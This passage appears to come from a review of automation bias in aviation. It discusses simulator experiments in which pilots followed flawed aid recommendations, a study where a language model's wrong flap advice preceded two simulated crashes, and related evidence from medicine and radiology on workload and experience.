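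The result looks stronger when considered with the 1994 route-planning experiment, where four of ten pilots with automatic proposals accepted a poor route, compared with one of ten who sketched their own. An exact test that combines the evidence from both experiments while keeping their data separate gives p ≈ 0.01. The tasks differed and nobody planned the combined test in advance, but it makes chance a less likely explanation for both results.

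Choosing Hanover has elements of both types of error that Ames defined. The pilot follows poor advice, as in a commission error, and overlooks a problem that the aid did not report, as in an omission error. An aid that recommends a complete plan can easily cause both at once.

Of the eight pilots who received only recommendations, five started from the computer's suggestions, and none of them considered traffic. Two of the three who ignored the suggestions did consider it. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning from the situation to a choice, instead of backwards from a recommendation, helps pilots think beyond the aid's limits. That is plausible, but the pilots chose whether to ignore the suggestions, and more careful pilots may have been more likely to do so.

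Removing the recommendations did not clearly solve the problem. Half of the pilots with highlights alone chose Hanover without considering traffic. The aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots said the colour put them off even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots in the control condition saw the same runway report without the colour and gave it little thought. With eight pilots per group, the differences among the three versions with highlights or recommendations are too small to distinguish reliably.

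The aid also saved time in an earlier scenario, an engine failure after leaving Geneva. Pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster on average than control pilots, and those with both features about 119 seconds faster, though only the second difference was significant at the 0.05 level. In the airport closure, no version of the aid significantly sped up decisions. The pilots had no urgent deadline there, so haste is unlikely to explain the errors.

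### Wrong advice from a language model

The planted errors described so far came from conventional automation or hand-written rules. Language models, which generate text in reply to questions, can also give wrong advice that no experimenter planned. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case from tests with 23 volunteer pilots in a home flight simulator. Airline pilots made up a smaller share of the volunteers than of US pilots overall.

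All the pilots flew with an assistant. Eleven could consult Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. It could search the aircraft's manuals and other aviation material. The others had LISA, a program that compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before takeoff. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the expected minimum of 2,650. All eleven pilots with the language model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA stayed on the ground. The result suggests that a timely warning helps. It does not show that the language model made pilots less watchful, because there was no unaided group and the model responded only to pilots' questions.

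The second scenario was a takeoff from a hot mountain airport in a heavily loaded aircraft, for which the correct flap setting was up. Two pilots asked the language model and got the wrong answer, which was to lower the flaps slightly, and both crashed. Arnold and colleagues call these the first simulated fatal accidents to which a language model's false answers contributed.

How much the advice contributed is unclear. Five of the nine pilots who did not use the model in that scenario crashed too. If the advice had made no difference, the probability that both users would be among the seven who crashed is:

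(7 / 11) × (6 / 10) ≈ 0.38

The two pilots also chose to ask, perhaps because they were less sure of what to do. The advice still lowered the aircraft's performance when it had little to spare, so it could well have mattered in these two flights.

Unlike the false fire message, the model's wrong answer about flaps matched what many pilots already believed, because most light training aircraft take off better with some flap. No gauge showed the error, and finding the right answer in a 419-page handbook would have taken far more effort than glancing at an engine temperature.

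### Trials without a planted error

Most other recent trials of cockpit assistants have focused on usefulness, workload and trust. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tested an AI assistant called AIR-DA in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, each pilot flew three phases of flight with and without the assistant while researchers tracked their eye movements. The comparison is sound and could show whether pilots look at their instruments less when they have help. But the article doesn't mention the assistant giving wrong advice or failing to give advice, and the team was still evaluating the data.

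Other trials have the same gap. Ternus (2024) used 18 pilots in an A320 simulator to test the usability of an AI system that monitors the route and suggests alternate airports. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that in May 2025 four test pilots flew a light aircraft with a digital co-pilot through simulated emergencies. Stanford University (2026) describes an assistant that searches checklists and manuals for pilots in an emergency. Its developers tested it in a simulator and then took it into the cockpit of a Learjet. None of these accounts describes a deliberate error by the assistant, and a pilot's approval of a working aid is little evidence of what the pilot will do when it fails.

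Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports that pilots want to know why a system recommends an airport and what its limitations are. In the Hanover scenario, pilots had heard that the aid considered only the factors in the table, but most of those with recommendations still overlooked the traffic, so knowing in general that an aid has limits does not necessarily make pilots think of the relevant one.

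The nearest modern counterpart to the crew comparison came from airlines' interest in flying with fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied flights on which one pilot is alone at the controls for part of the time. EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025) covers experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024, in normal flight and with failures. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports the project's conclusion that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two.

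That conclusion doesn't settle whether a second pilot catches the automation's mistakes. The project's question about safety was much broader. According to EASA's record of a planning meeting, one of the project's researchers said that about ten crews per task would be too few for statistically relevant results.

### Workload and experience

Reviews generally agree that demanding work makes people rely more on automation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time as conditions that make automation bias more likely in medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In his thesis, Zhang found that people without specialist knowledge relied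 too much on AI, especially when decisions were hard and after repeated use.

Time pressure also made Mosier's regional pilots less accurate, though the experiment found no evidence that they relied more on automation than on other sources. The Hanover errors occurred without time pressure, so pilots can make errors even when they aren't rushed.

The evidence on experience is much less consistent. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, written for people who work on patient safety, calls it conflicting. In the GPS experiment, novices often overestimated the reliability of the false data, whereas experienced pilots were more cautious. Arnold and colleagues found no significant effect of age or experience, but with 23 pilots they could have detected only a large effect.

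Automation bias depends heavily on whether participants know and care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the others tested paid online workers on subjects they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic tasks found it to be much weaker.

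The survey's numbers should be read with some care, because it covers nine studies but its groups add up to ten. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so some of the four may have missed a real effect. The diversion experiment is a counterexample, since professional pilots doing a realistic task appeared to rely heavily on poor advice.

The clearest comparison of experience levels comes from a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

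| Experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the beginners. If pilots followed the same pattern, comparing captains with first officers might show no difference, and researchers would need to include both newly qualified and long-serving pilots to find one. However, a pilot has limited time to respond to a fire warning, whereas radiologists can study an image for as long as they like.
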